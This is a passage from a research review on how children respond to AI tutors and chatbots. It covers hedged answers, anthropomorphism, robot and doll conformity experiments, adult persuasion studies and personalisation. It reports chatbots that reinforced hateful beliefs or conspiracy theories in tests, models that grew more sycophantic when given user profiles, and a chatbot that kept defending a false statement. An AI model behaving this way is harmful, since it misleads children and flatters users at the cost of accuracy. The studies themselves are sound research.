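| Well-calibrated (invented) | 125 | 64% | 2.3% |

The last two tutors hedge equally often, but a pupil who checked only the hedged answers would catch 80 of the well-calibrated tutor's errors and 25 of the other's.

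Misplaced hedges also make people doubt correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers hedged every wrong response and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the wrong responses fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. They could do this only because they already knew which responses were wrong.

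When the AI's own uncertainty determined which responses were hedged, 69% of the hedges were on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. But acceptance of correct responses fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged.

There is very little direct evidence on how children respond to hedged AI answers. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty, but it doesn't give the learners' ages.

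In one study, 115 pupils aged about 7 to 18 designed chatbots in workshops and could set each one's confidence from 1 (explicit hedging) to 3 (direct assertion). The average setting was 2.68 among primary pupils, 2.62 among 10- to 13-year-olds and 2.29 among 14- to 18-year-olds. None of the primary pupils' chatbots had the lowest setting. The older pupils more often wanted a chatbot to admit its limits. However, each age group attended a different kind of workshop, so age may not explain the difference.

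Some pupils understood that a chatbot can sound confident and still be wrong. One pupil in the 10-to-13 group turned the confidence "way up" on a chatbot designed to give wrong answers, but chose a medium setting for a schoolwork chatbot so that it would accept corrections. A high-school pupil found that a chatbot set to be highly confident and assertive kept defending a false statement, then changed its answer after the pupil lowered both settings. But Ozturk and colleagues found that several pupils made their chatbots sound as confident as possible even after learning that confident AI can be wrong.

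Matching an AI tutor's expressed confidence more closely to its accuracy may help older pupils more than younger ones. If seven- and eight-year-olds don't yet give credit for justified doubt, a tutor that expresses it may seem less clever to them than a chatbot that always sounds sure. An adult could explain that "I'm not sure" is a reason to check that answer.

A tutor can also express doubt about only the uncertain part of an answer. It could say that the First World War began in 1914, then add that historians disagree about which government was most to blame. Since four- and five-year-olds didn't hold a person's earlier hesitation against her later answers, there is some reason to hope that doubt about the blame wouldn't make a child doubt the date.

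## Does a human-like manner make children trust a machine more?

A human-like manner makes children feel closer to a machine but seems to have less effect on whether they believe what the machine tells them. When children judge a machine as a source of facts, they seem to care most about what it knows. Much of the evidence comes from robots and written transcripts, so applying it to AI tutors requires inference.

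Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People often confuse it with the features that encourage it, such as a maths tutor's cartoon face, friendly voice or warm wording, which a designer can change. A pupil attributes thought to the tutor if she believes that it remembers her mistakes and works out what to ask next, and feeling if she believes that it is pleased when she succeeds. A message such as "I'm proud of you" is warm whether or not she believes it.

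### Why children see a mind in a chatbot

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) draws on a theory by Epley and colleagues that gives three reasons why people anthropomorphise. People know human minds best, so they use them as a model for unfamiliar things. They want to predict what a thing will do, and imagining its intentions helps. They also want company, so people who lack it should be more likely to see a machine as a companion.

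Jayathilake and Ma reviewed 35 studies of under-18s using chatbots built on language models. In 19 studies they linked anthropomorphism to a human-like persona, such as a named character with a backstory, in 16 to supportive companionship, and in 14 to help that adapts to the child. So even a tutor without a name or face may seem to have a mind, because a program that asks harder questions as a pupil improves looks as though it intends to teach her. Ten studies involved non-human characters, such as penguins and talking trees, so a character doesn't have to look human for children to treat it as a person.

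The review is more useful for identifying features that might encourage anthropomorphism than for judging how much each one matters. Only three of the 35 studies were purely quantitative, and most lasted one session or a few. Jayathilake and Ma compiled features that other researchers had held responsible, but few of those researchers had tested them one at a time.

### Human-like bodies and voices

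A human-like body may affect how very young children use a machine's track record. In an experiment by Brink and Wellman (2020), described by Xu and He, three-year-olds preferred to learn new words from a robot that had named familiar objects correctly rather than one that had named them wrongly. But when the machines had no human-like features, their past accuracy made no difference. The human-like features may have led the children to judge the robots as they would judge people, and didn't simply make them more gullible.

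By age five, children seem to need less encouragement to side with an accurate robot. The five-year-olds in Goldman and colleagues' studies did so with robots that showed few signs of having intentions.

A smart speaker has no human-like body, but its speech alone can suggest a mind. Xu and Warschauer (2020) asked children aged 3 to 6 about Google Assistant after the children had talked to it. Most believed that it could think and remember, but fewer believed that it had emotions. Those who thought it was clever often pointed to its ability to hold a conversation. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) similarly found that most Scottish children aged 6 to 11 overestimated how intelligent smart speakers were but were unsure whether the speakers had feelings. Current AI tutors converse far better than those speakers did, so they may seem even more capable of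 thought.

### Robots with a mind, a heart or a body

Children's own beliefs about a machine are hard to study separately because a child who thinks a robot is clever may also think it is kind. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, avoided this problem by telling children what each robot could do. In three studies, 287 children aged six to nine saw pictures of NAO robots that differed only in colour.

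The experimenter said that the "Mind" robot could figure things out, remember, make choices and talk. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "Body" robot could feel hungry, tired, sick or in pain. A fourth robot could do none of these things.

In the second study, the experimenter also told the children what each robot could not do and checked that they understood. The table shows these 96 children's average ratings on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

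| Question | No abilities | Mind | Heart | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to you? | 0.52 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Would you want to be its friend? | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| How nice is it? | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| How smart is it? | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |

Children found robots with any human-like ability more appealing than a robot with none. They thought the Heart robot was the nicest, but they most wanted to learn from the Mind robot. Older children rated the Heart and Body robots as less smart than younger children did, but they didn't rate the Mind robot as smarter. The older children therefore seem to have understood better that a robot could have feelings without being clever.

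The third study tested trust with another 96 children. Half of them heard two robots give different made-up names for an object and chose between the names. Children aged seven and a half and older chose the Mind robot's name over the Heart robot's more often than chance, at an estimated rate of at least 63%. Each extra year of age multiplied the odds of choosing the Mind robot's name by about 1.5.

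The other half of the children made a social choice. The experimenter said that each robot had given some stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and asked which robot's donation the child would match. Children of all ages showed no preference between the Mind robot and the Heart robot. They didn't favour the Heart robot over the Body robot on either facts or sharing, but those aged eight and a half and over favoured the Mind robot over the Body robot across the two tasks.

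The sharing result is hard to interpret. The experimenter never said how much each robot had given, so a child might have assumed that the nice robot gave the most, and might have preferred to keep more cookies. The third study also used the earlier descriptions, which didn't say what the robots couldn't do, and it had no comprehension checks. Some children may have assumed that the Heart robot could also think, which would have made it seem more like the Mind robot. The preference for the Mind robot on facts is therefore the more reliable result.

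If this result applies to AI tutors, convincing an eight-year-old that a tutor has feelings won't do much to make her believe its history answers, but convincing her that it understands and remembers things may do more.

### Knowledge or thought?

Children may have trusted the Mind robot more because they thought it knew a lot, rather than because they thought it could think. After the word game, Flanagan and colleagues asked the four- to seven-year-olds about the robot. Those who believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions had trusted it more. Believing it could think for itself, or could tell good from bad, made no detectable difference. The researchers also asked whether it had feelings or could be a friend, but their article mentions no effect of either belief on trust.

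This result conflicts with Brink and Wellman's study, which found a moderate link between trusting a robot and believing that it had a mind. Age may be one reason, since Brink and Wellman studied three-year-olds. Flanagan and colleagues' result is also less certain because they asked their questions after the game. A child who had stopped trusting the robot because of its mistakes may then have said that it didn't know much.

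Still, other evidence suggests that children pay attention to a machine's competence. Ozturk and colleagues describe research by Van Brummelen and colleagues in which children judging assistants such as Alexa most often mentioned the assistants' competence and predictability. The children's trust changed most when they learned where the assistant got its information, which is a reasonable thing to care about and has little to do with whether the assistant seems human.

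### Storytelling with Fluffo

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, studied what younger children think of a modern chatbot and recorded their brain activity while they used it. Twenty-three children aged five and six made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. They also made up stories with a parent, and then with Fluffo and the parent together.

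Afterwards, the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. Fluffo averaged 4.4 out of 5 for knowing and learning and 3.6 for feelings, while the parent averaged 4.9 for both. Children this age may therefore see a chatbot as closer to a person in knowledge than in feeling, but the study included so few children that this difference could be due to chance.

The researchers measured brain activity with a cap that shines near-infrared light through the scalp to track oxygen in the blood. They were especially interested in a region at the front of the brain that people use to think about what others know or intend. Children who believed more strongly that Fluffo could see and hear had more activity in this region when they were alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (a correlation of −0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest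 that the children worked harder to understand Fluffo when alone with it, and that a parent made this easier.

The study is too small to establish this. Only 18 children had usable brain recordings, so a measured correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new to the children. The researchers also compared each session with the average of all three, so high activity in one session would tend to make activity in another look low.

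Children who showed more activity while alone with Fluffo also said they felt more scared, so a human-like machine might unsettle some children rather than win their trust. But most of the children gave fear the lowest rating, and the researchers asked about fear only after all three sessions.

The study tested whether children who saw Fluffo as more human-like talked with it more or preferred it as a partner, and found no clear sign of either. It didn't measure trust. Eight of the 19 children who named a favourite session chose the one with Fluffo alone, and four chose the one with their parent alone. Yet the children exchanged more than four times as many turns per minute with their parent as with Fluffo. Part of this gap may have arisen because a researcher checked each of Fluffo's messages before the program spoke it.

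### Play or belief?

Children who ask a machine personal questions may think it has a life of its own, but Xu and He argue that they may also be playing. A child may want to test the machine or hear a funny answer while knowing that it isn't a person.

As evidence, Xu and He point out that children ask fewer personal questions over time. When Kanda and colleagues (2007) put a robot in an elementary school for two months, children asked it many personal questions at first but fewer later. The eight- to ten-year-olds in Oh and colleagues' chatbot study also began with questions such as whether it went to school, then asked more for help and information. Xu and He reason that if the children had believed they were getting to know a social being, they would have asked more personal questions as the relationship grew.

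That reasoning isn't conclusive, because people also stop asking a new friend's age once they know it. A better test is to ask children to explain their answers. Oh and colleagues asked children whether it was okay to leave Alexa in the cold or throw it in a box. Children who objected often did so because the device was useful and expensive, not because it might suffer. One child said, "It's like buying an entire house and smashing it."

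Adults who see a child chat with a machine or treat it gently may therefore overestimate how human she thinks it is. But knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't stop a child from enjoying the attention. Jayathilake and Ma found studies in which children treated a chatbot as both a friend and a machine.

### A chatbot that claims to care

A chatbot with a relational style presents itself as a caring partner, speaking warmly in the first person and promising support. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared this with a transparent style, in which the chatbot is kind but says it has no feelings. They recruited 284 pairs, each an American parent and a child aged 11 to 15, and registered their plan before analysing the results.

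Everyone read two short conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas for a project. In one, the chatbot said "I care" and promised to be there at any time. In the other, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings and that many students feel left out in such situations. In both, it encouraged the pupil to talk to the group again. The table gives the young people's average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

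| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |

The chatbot's style clearly affected how close the young people felt to it, but had a much smaller effect on their trust. The researchers also don't list trust among the effects that held up after they accounted for factors such as previous AI use. The study is only weak evidence that a chatbot can drop the relational style without seeming less helpful. The researchers conclude that young people found the two styles similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness could be due to chance, but that difference was larger than the difference in trust.

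The trust question was also broad, since trusting the chatbot might mean trusting it to keep a secret, to be kind or to be right. Readers didn't talk to a chatbot themselves or have to decide whether to believe a doubtful fact. The pupil's lines also differed between the two conversations. The pupil's day was "awful" in the relational one but "wasn't good" in the transparent one, so the ratings may partly reflect that difference.

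A live experiment that Xu and He describe gives some support to the trust result. Van Straten and colleagues had seven- to ten-year-olds talk to a NAO robot, which made small talk with some of them, such as asking how they were. Those children reported trusting the robot more than the others did, apparently because it seemed better able to see things from their point of view. Again, the researchers measured general trust in the robot, not whether the children believed what it said.

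Research on chatbot users in general comes closer to measuring belief, but its results are inconsistent. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites evidence that an AI's warmth nudges people to accept its answers when they are very uncertain, as pupils often are with a new topic. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes one study in which warmth didn't make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. If children respond like the people in the second study, a friendly tutor could make a bad explanation more convincing.

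### Which teenagers preferred the relational style

Kim and colleagues also asked the young people which chatbot they would rather use, and the parents which one they would prefer for their child. Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% of the young people chose the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents chose the relational one less often (53%) and the transparent one more often (29%). The young people's percentages exclude 27 who didn't want to chat with either and four who weren't sure. Of all 284 young people, about 60% chose the relational chatbot.

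According to their parents, young people who preferred the relational style had weaker family relationships than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. The relational and transparent groups differed by 5.3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Those who preferred the relational style also reported more stress (by 4.2 points) and more anxiety (by 6.4 points) than those who preferred the transparent one, and they had weaker relationships with other children than those who liked both. There was no clear difference in parents' ratings of depressive symptoms.

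Most teenagers in the study by Kim and colleagues preferred the relational style, and the typical young person who did was not in distress. Their average anxiety score was 51, where 50 is the norm for children. The small group who preferred the transparent style (about 35 young people) had an unusually low average of 45. Kim and colleagues describe socially and emotionally vulnerable teenagers as especially drawn to the relational style, which is true only relative to this less anxious group.

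The study also can't show whether weaker relationships led anyone to prefer a caring chatbot. More than half of these young people had already used companion apps, which might have affected both their preferences and their relationships.

### The case for a warm tutor

A pupil who likes her AI tutor may work for longer and admit confusion that she would hide from a class. Jayathilake and Ma describe children who felt comfortable with chatbots because the chatbots seemed non-judgemental, and systems that encouraged silent children to speak. Warmth might therefore help pupils who rarely ask a teacher for help.

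Some evidence links rapport to learning. Xu and He describe a study by Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) in which children worked with a computer tutor that spoke African American Vernacular English. These children built more rapport with the tutor, engaged more deeply and learned more. However, the dialect may have helped because it was familiar rather than because it made the tutor seem warm.

Seeing a machine as similar to themselves may also help children deal with its mistakes. In the storytelling study where children often went along with an AI's misunderstandings, those who thought the AI was more like them were more likely to try to correct it. A pupil who corrects a tutor that has misheard her will probably learn more than one who lets the mistake pass. But the researchers measured this belief and didn't change it, so something else may explain the link. For example, more talkative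 children might have been more likely both to identify with the AI and to correct it.

The best evidence is for dialogue. In a study by Xu and colleagues (2022), three- to six-year-olds read a story with an AI that asked questions and responded to their answers, and they understood the story about as well as children who read with a person. The study's title, as listed in Xu's *Different but complementary* (2024), attributes the benefit of dialogue to greater engagement. In later work, which Xu and He describe, some children talked to an agent that responded to what they said, while others talked to one that gave generic feedback. Both groups responded equally often at first, but over time children engaged more with the responsive agent. An AI tutor can respond to what children say without claiming to care about them.

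The main risk of a relational style is emotional reliance, where children turn to a chatbot for comfort and turn to other people less. Kim and colleagues didn't measure this, and a preference for one transcript over another is only weak evidence of it. Jayathilake and Ma's review gives more direct reasons for concern. In some studies, children told chatbots about secrets, family conflicts and suicidal thoughts because they didn't fear being judged. Some saw a chatbot as a parental figure, and some adolescents saw one as a romantic partner. Most of these studies were too short to show whether such attachments last or replace human ones.

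A human-like manner that lets a shy pupil ask about fractions could lead a lonely pupil to confide in the tutor instead of a person. If the link with weaker family relationships is real, a tutor that claims to care will attract some of the pupils who have the fewest other people to ask.

The case for encouragement and attentive questions is therefore much stronger than the case for claims of affection. None of these studies compared children's learning from a tutor that claimed to have feelings with their learning from an equally kind tutor that didn't. But a tutor can point out that a pupil has found her own mistake, and ask how she spotted it, without claiming to be proud of her.

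## Can a machine change a child's opinions and moral judgements?

A machine can change what some children say about right and wrong within a few minutes. In a 2018 experiment, children who heard a talking doll call teasing and hitting "OK" became more likely to say the same. A hidden person controlled the doll, and the researchers didn't check whether any of the children still thought so the next day, so any claim about how an AI tutor affects a child's opinions over a school year is an inference.

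A child may agree with a machine without changing her mind. She may be joking, or she may not want to argue. To tell the difference, researchers can ask her again in private or a month later, or watch what she does.

### Three robots and an eye test

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested whether 43 British children aged seven to nine would go along with a group of robots that gave obviously wrong answers. They adapted a 1951 experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as another line. Before each student answered, several people who were secretly working with Asch answered aloud. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them about a third of the time, although a quarter never did.

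In the 2018 version, 22 children sat at a table with three small NAO robots, while 21 others did the task without robots. The experimenter called the task an "eye test". The robots answered before the child and sometimes turned to look at the child afterwards.

The children sitting with robots made more mistakes than the children without them in the rounds where the robots were wrong. The two groups did about equally well in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots weren't just distracting. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would have matched it about half the time, because two of the three lines were wrong in each round.

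Sixty adults took the same test. They went along with a group of three people but not with three robots. Children of seven to nine therefore seem more open to pressure from machines than adults are, but nobody aged 10 to 17 took part. The researchers didn't test children alongside other children, because it is hard to train several children to act convincingly. So we can't tell whether the robots influenced the children more than classmates would have.

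People may conform because they treat other people's answers as information or because they want the group to accept them. Asch's task mostly tests the desire for acceptance, since anyone can see which line is right. In research, adults who write their answers down privately tend to resist the group. The children answered aloud, so some may have named the wrong line while still believing their own eyes. Vollmer and colleagues add that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had put the robots there. An AI tutor that a school provides has similar backing from adults.

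An AI tutor is usually alone with the child, so it can't apply group pressure. But adults conform more when the right answer is unclear, and whether a war was fair is much less clear than the length of a line. A child might therefore treat a tutor's verdict as evidence of the right answer. Adults also conform far less if even one other person breaks with the group. If this applies to children and tutors, a parent who openly disagrees with a tutor's opinion could greatly reduce its influence. In the experiments with preschoolers and unreliable speakers, a second speaker likewise helped the children only if she offered a different answer.

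### A doll that said hitting was OK

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) studied moral judgements directly. Forty American children aged 4 to 10 watched five short videos on a tablet, each with a question about whether something was "OK or not OK". Two questions were moral, about teasing and hitting another child, and three were about social conventions, such as taking out a toy during snack time or wearing a costume to daycare.

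Each child first answered alone. Twelve of the children then played noughts and crosses with My Friend Cayla, a doll that looks and sounds like a toddler, and 14 played with an adult. These children then heard their partner say that everything was OK, and answered the same questions again. The partner never argued. Another 14 children answered twice without a partner.

The researchers counted how often children switched from "not OK" to "OK". The table shows the median share of answers children changed, and whether each group differed from children without a partner by more than chance would easily explain.

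| Questions | With the adult | With the doll |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 40%, clear difference | 20%, borderline difference |
| Social conventions | 67%, clear difference | 33%, no clear difference |
| Moral | 0%, no clear difference | 0%, some difference |

Williams and colleagues conclude that the doll influenced children's moral judgements but not their judgements about conventions. This surprised them, because children are usually easier to influence on conventions, which they see as more arbitrary.

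The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A median of zero means that at least half of the children with the doll changed neither of their moral answers, so the result depends on a few children in a group of 12. The researchers also made six comparisons. If neither partner had any effect, six independent comparisons would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one apparent effect. After a common correction for multiple comparisons, only the adult's overall influence would remain statistically significant. The children with the doll did change some answers about conventions, but the study was too small to tell whether the doll was the reason.

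Some of the children may have been testing the doll. When it first said that something was OK, one child stared at it and chose "not OK". When the doll gave the same answer to the next question, the child looked at it again and chose "OK" for that question and the next two. Williams and colleagues suggest that children may have wanted to see how the doll would react, or felt freer to break a rule because it wouldn't judge them.

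The doll failed to get children to misbehave. In a second task, a researcher gave 31 of the children a box with a treat inside, asked them not to look, and left for up to five minutes. If the child had a partner, the doll or the adult encouraged the child once a minute to open the box. Eight children opened it, including six of the 12 who were with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, about as long as children who had no partner. One boy moved the box away and told the doll that it was "being very naughty".

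So a child may repeat a machine's opinion without acting on it. However, the children seem to have treated the doll as a younger child who needed to learn the rules. An AI tutor usually sounds like a knowledgeable adult, and Williams and colleagues expect a machine that looks or sounds like an adult to have more influence. A tutor can also give reasons and answer objections, which the doll didn't do. But a commercial tutor is very unlikely to approve of hitting. It is more likely to influence a child on questions where thoughtful adults disagree.

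The children's opinions of the doll didn't predict how much it influenced them. One child never gave in to the doll and often scolded it, but said afterwards that it always told the truth. Only 11 children answered that question, so the researchers could have missed a real link. Still, asking children whether they trust an AI tutor may reveal little about whether it affects their judgement.

### A made-up word that followed children home

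Children can also pick up a machine's way of talking and use it with other people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 22 American children aged 5 to 10 chatted with an animated character on a tablet. A hidden researcher decided what it said. The character told the children that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that they could say "bungo" to remind it to speed up. Fourteen children used the word the first time the character slowed down, and the rest learned it after one to three reminders.

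The children then talked to a second character, to a parent, and to a researcher they didn't know. Each conversation partner spoke more slowly at some point, without mentioning the word. Parents did this again at home, usually within a day.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
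| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

Because "bungo" is a made-up word, the children must have learned it in the study. They said it matter-of-factly to the second character and usually as a joke to their parents. One girl grinned at her mother and said, "You're not a robot, mama!" With the researcher, most children waited politely for the researcher to finish.

These results are fairly reassuring about manners, since most of the children didn't treat a stranger like a machine. The results from home are less certain, because they were reported by parents who knew what the study was about. The character also taught the word openly and gave the children a reason to use it, whereas in everyday life children would more often pick up expressions that nobody had pointed out. According to GeekWire, Hiniker said that assistants such as Siri or Alexa might still influence children's habits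 in subtle ways.

Children can learn a new word without changing their opinions, but a child who repeats a tutor's description of a group of people may also repeat the judgement it contains. The study can't show whether that happens, because "bungo" doesn't express a judgement.

These three experiments took place before children commonly talked to language models, and none dealt with political beliefs or ideas about gender. Their machines either spoke a few fixed lines or were controlled by a person, while a current AI tutor can argue a point for as long as the child keeps replying.

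### Adults and seven minutes of persuasion

Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes two large experiments on AI's ability to persuade adults, which involved 14,779 people in Britain and appeared in October 2026 as *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Participants talked with an AI for about seven minutes on average. The researchers compared people who had talked to a persuasive AI with a control group, and measured what participants did, such as whether they signed a real petition and how they divided a donation to charity.

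These outcomes are more convincing than a change on an opinion scale, because signing a real petition has consequences even if the participant only wants to please the experimenter. They also contrast with the doll's failure to get children to open a box. But signing a petition takes little effort and breaks no rule. A decision made soon after a conversation also doesn't show whether the person would make the same choice a month later.

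A ten-year-old may be easier or harder to persuade than these adults. The robots influenced children more easily, and children know fewer counterarguments. But an argument can persuade a child only if she follows it, and a seven-year-old may not understand one that would convince an adult. The purpose of the conversation also matters. A pupil usually asks an AI tutor for help with a task, and a tutor that explains both sides of a tax debate isn't trying to persuade her to take one.

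However, young people do ask chatbots about politics. Children of the Digital Age cites a Pew Research Center finding that about one in five American teenagers used chatbots to get news. A teenager who asks what happened in an election will often also get an explanation of why it happened, which may favour one side even if it isn't meant to persuade.

### How chatbots respond to hateful opinions

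A chatbot's influence on a child's values depends partly on how it responds when the child expresses an opinion. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested this in 2026 with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. Children of the Digital Age reports that its researchers held 180 test conversations with ten AI systems and examined 1,800 responses to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They judged whether each response challenged, reinforced or intensified the harmful belief.

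About one in thirty responses from the mainstream systems received a high-risk rating. These responses were more likely to support a baseless conspiracy theory than to encourage violence. AI companions posed more risk than general-purpose assistants, and mainstream systems became more likely to give potentially harmful responses as conversations went on.

If each response independently carried a one-in-thirty risk, a ten-response conversation would have about a 29% chance of including at least one high-risk response. The real chance was probably lower, because high-risk responses tend to cluster in the same conversations. If they clustered completely, only about 3% of conversations would contain any. A parent who tries one nasty question and gets a sensible answer has therefore learned little about later answers.

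The rate comes from tests in which the researchers deliberately brought up hateful beliefs, so it doesn't describe ordinary homework. They measured what the systems said, not what any child came to believe. A teenager who has just been rejected and keeps asking a companion app what is wrong with girls is closer to the tested situation than a child who asks about photosynthesis. A 2026 review by Kunst and colleagues, also described in Children of the Digital Age, examines how AI could contribute to radicalisation through repeated exposure to extreme ideas, encouragement of harmful beliefs and a person's wish to belong. The review identifies a possible influence on children but doesn't establish how large it is.

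Few British children seem to use chatbots mainly as companions. On 24 November 2026, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published survey results alongside *Artificial Intimacy*, a collection of research on AI companions. About 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or for someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's report on the survey, *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. More than a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily. These figures suggest how many children might be exposed to a companion's views, but they don't measure any effect on beliefs. Children who use a chatbot only for homework can also absorb opinions from it.

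### Advice, vocabulary, examples and omissions

Explicit advice is the easiest influence to notice. Internet Matters (2025) found that 23% of British children who had used a chatbot had asked one for advice. If a tutor tells a child to stop speaking to a friend who lied, a parent who reads the conversation can see the advice and disagree, and the child can see that she has been given an opinion. The Uppsala children were willing to ask ChatGPT about other people's behaviour, which suggests that such questions aren't unusual.

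The influence of a tutor's word choice is harder to spot. Suppose a pupil asks about a railway strike. One tutor writes that workers "caused disruption by refusing to work", and another that they "stopped work to demand safer conditions". Both descriptions could be accurate, but a child who knows nothing else about the strike may get a different idea from each of who was in the right.

Examples can have a similar effect, and a single family may be unable to notice it. If a maths tutor makes the engineer in its word problems a man 70% of the time, a child who sees ten of these problems would typically meet seven male engineers. But a tutor that chose men and women equally often would also produce seven or more men in about 17% of sets of ten, so a parent couldn't tell the two tutors apart from one evening's homework. A researcher with 1,000 problems could easily tell, because the second tutor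 would almost never produce 700 male engineers by chance.

Omissions are even harder to challenge, because the child has no statement to object to. A child who asks whether people should eat meat might get a careful answer about protein, iron and cost that never mentions animals. The child might then never learn that many people see eating meat as a moral question.

Asking an AI tutor for its opinions would miss most of the values it conveys. The tutor might decline to take sides on strikes, gender or meat and still favour one view in its ordinary lessons. To measure this, researchers would need to ask it for many routine explanations, then record who appears in them, which reasons they include and how they describe each side. They would also need to test the product that children use, since an operator's hidden instructions can change a model's answers. Even then, they would need an experiment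 with children to find out what children take from what the tutor says.

AI toys raise the same problem for younger children, who are less likely to know that a question is contested. A commentary by Santa Clara University (2025) drew on NBC News's reporting about such toys and had the phrase "toy takes on Taiwan" in its title. China's government claims Taiwan as part of China, while Taiwan has its own elected government. If a toy stated either side's position as fact, a five-year-old would have no reason to suspect a dispute. NBC News also reported that a search for AI toys on Amazon returned more than 1,000 products, so parents can't assume that anyone has checked the one they buy.

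One answer from a toy doesn't show how often the toy gives that answer, or whether a child would remember it. A five-year-old is unlikely to ask about Taiwan. She is much more likely to ask why a friend has two mothers or why a man is sleeping in a doorway, and the same toy would also answer those questions.

### From one conversation to a school year

The biggest gap is in long-term evidence. In 2018, Vollmer and colleagues wrote that little was known about how exposure to social robots affects children's development over time. Neither their experiment nor the study with the doll followed children after the session. The study of "bungo" followed children for about a day.

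A short experiment can't show how much a machine changes a child's opinions in the long term, because that depends on how quickly each influence fades. If, hypothetically, one conversation a week moved a child's opinion by 1 point on a 100-point scale, the total change over time would depend on how much of it faded between conversations.

| Share that fades each week | Change after 1 conversation | Change after 40 conversations |
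|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 9.9 points |
| 5% | 1 point | 17.4 points |

An experiment with a single session would find the same 1-point effect in all three cases. By the end of a school year, the last child's opinion would have moved nearly nine times as far as the first child's. The calculation is too simple in at least two ways. Hearing the same point for the fortieth time probably has less effect than hearing it the first time, and children also hear other views from parents, friends and teachers. A child who often talks with them may end up close to where she began.

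A better study would randomly assign classes to versions of an AI tutor that taught the same material but differed in one small way, such as whether they described strikes mainly through the workers' demands or the passengers' delays. Researchers would ask for the pupils' opinions before the study, at the end of the school year and some months later. They would need to ask in private, without the tutor present, to reduce the chance that pupils were merely going along with it. They should also ask pupils for the best argument for the other side, because a tutor could leave a child's opinion unchanged but make her less able to understand people who disagree.

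Such a study would be difficult to run. Parents might reasonably object to an experiment that tries to shift their children's views, even slightly, and the company might update its model halfway through the year. Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing tutors that schools already use, but those tutors would differ in many ways at once, and the schools that chose them might too.

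## What does personalisation add to a tutor's influence?

Personalisation can help an AI tutor work out what help a pupil needs, but a stored profile also makes many language models more likely to agree with the user. The profile can also change the feedback a model gives on the same piece of work. Most of the evidence comes from tests with invented students or experiments with adults, so applying it to children is an inference.

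### Difficulty, manner and viewpoint

Suppose a tutor has stored three notes about the ten-year-old who asked about the First World War: she mixes up dates, likes football and has a grandfather in the army. The tutor could adapt the lesson's difficulty by giving her extra practice with the order of events, and its examples by telling her about soldiers playing football during the Christmas truce of 1914. It could also adapt the lesson's viewpoint by leaving out criticism of the generals that it would include for a classmate.

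Extra practice is easy to evaluate with a short test on the dates she mixed up, but no test can show whether she ought to have heard the criticism. The choice of examples can also affect viewpoint. A lesson built around a football match may hold her attention, but it gives a gentler picture of the war than one built around casualty lists.

### How a profile enters an answer

Besides saved facts about a pupil, a tutor with memory may add a summary of earlier chats, or some of the old messages, to the model's input before her question. Unless the operator filters the notes, the note about the grandfather will be included whether the girl asks about birthday presents or the conduct of the generals.

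Many children share personal information that these tools could store. Herbert and colleagues found that 32% of Australian 10- to 17-year-olds who had used an AI assistant or companion had shared personal or potentially sensitive information with it, and 12% had shared secrets.

A model can also infer things that a user never states. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked two models to infer each student's political views from the chats. By the students' own ratings, GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. A ten-year-old's homework chats probably reveal less about politics, but they might reveal her first language or her family's religion.

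### Tutors that give in to pressure

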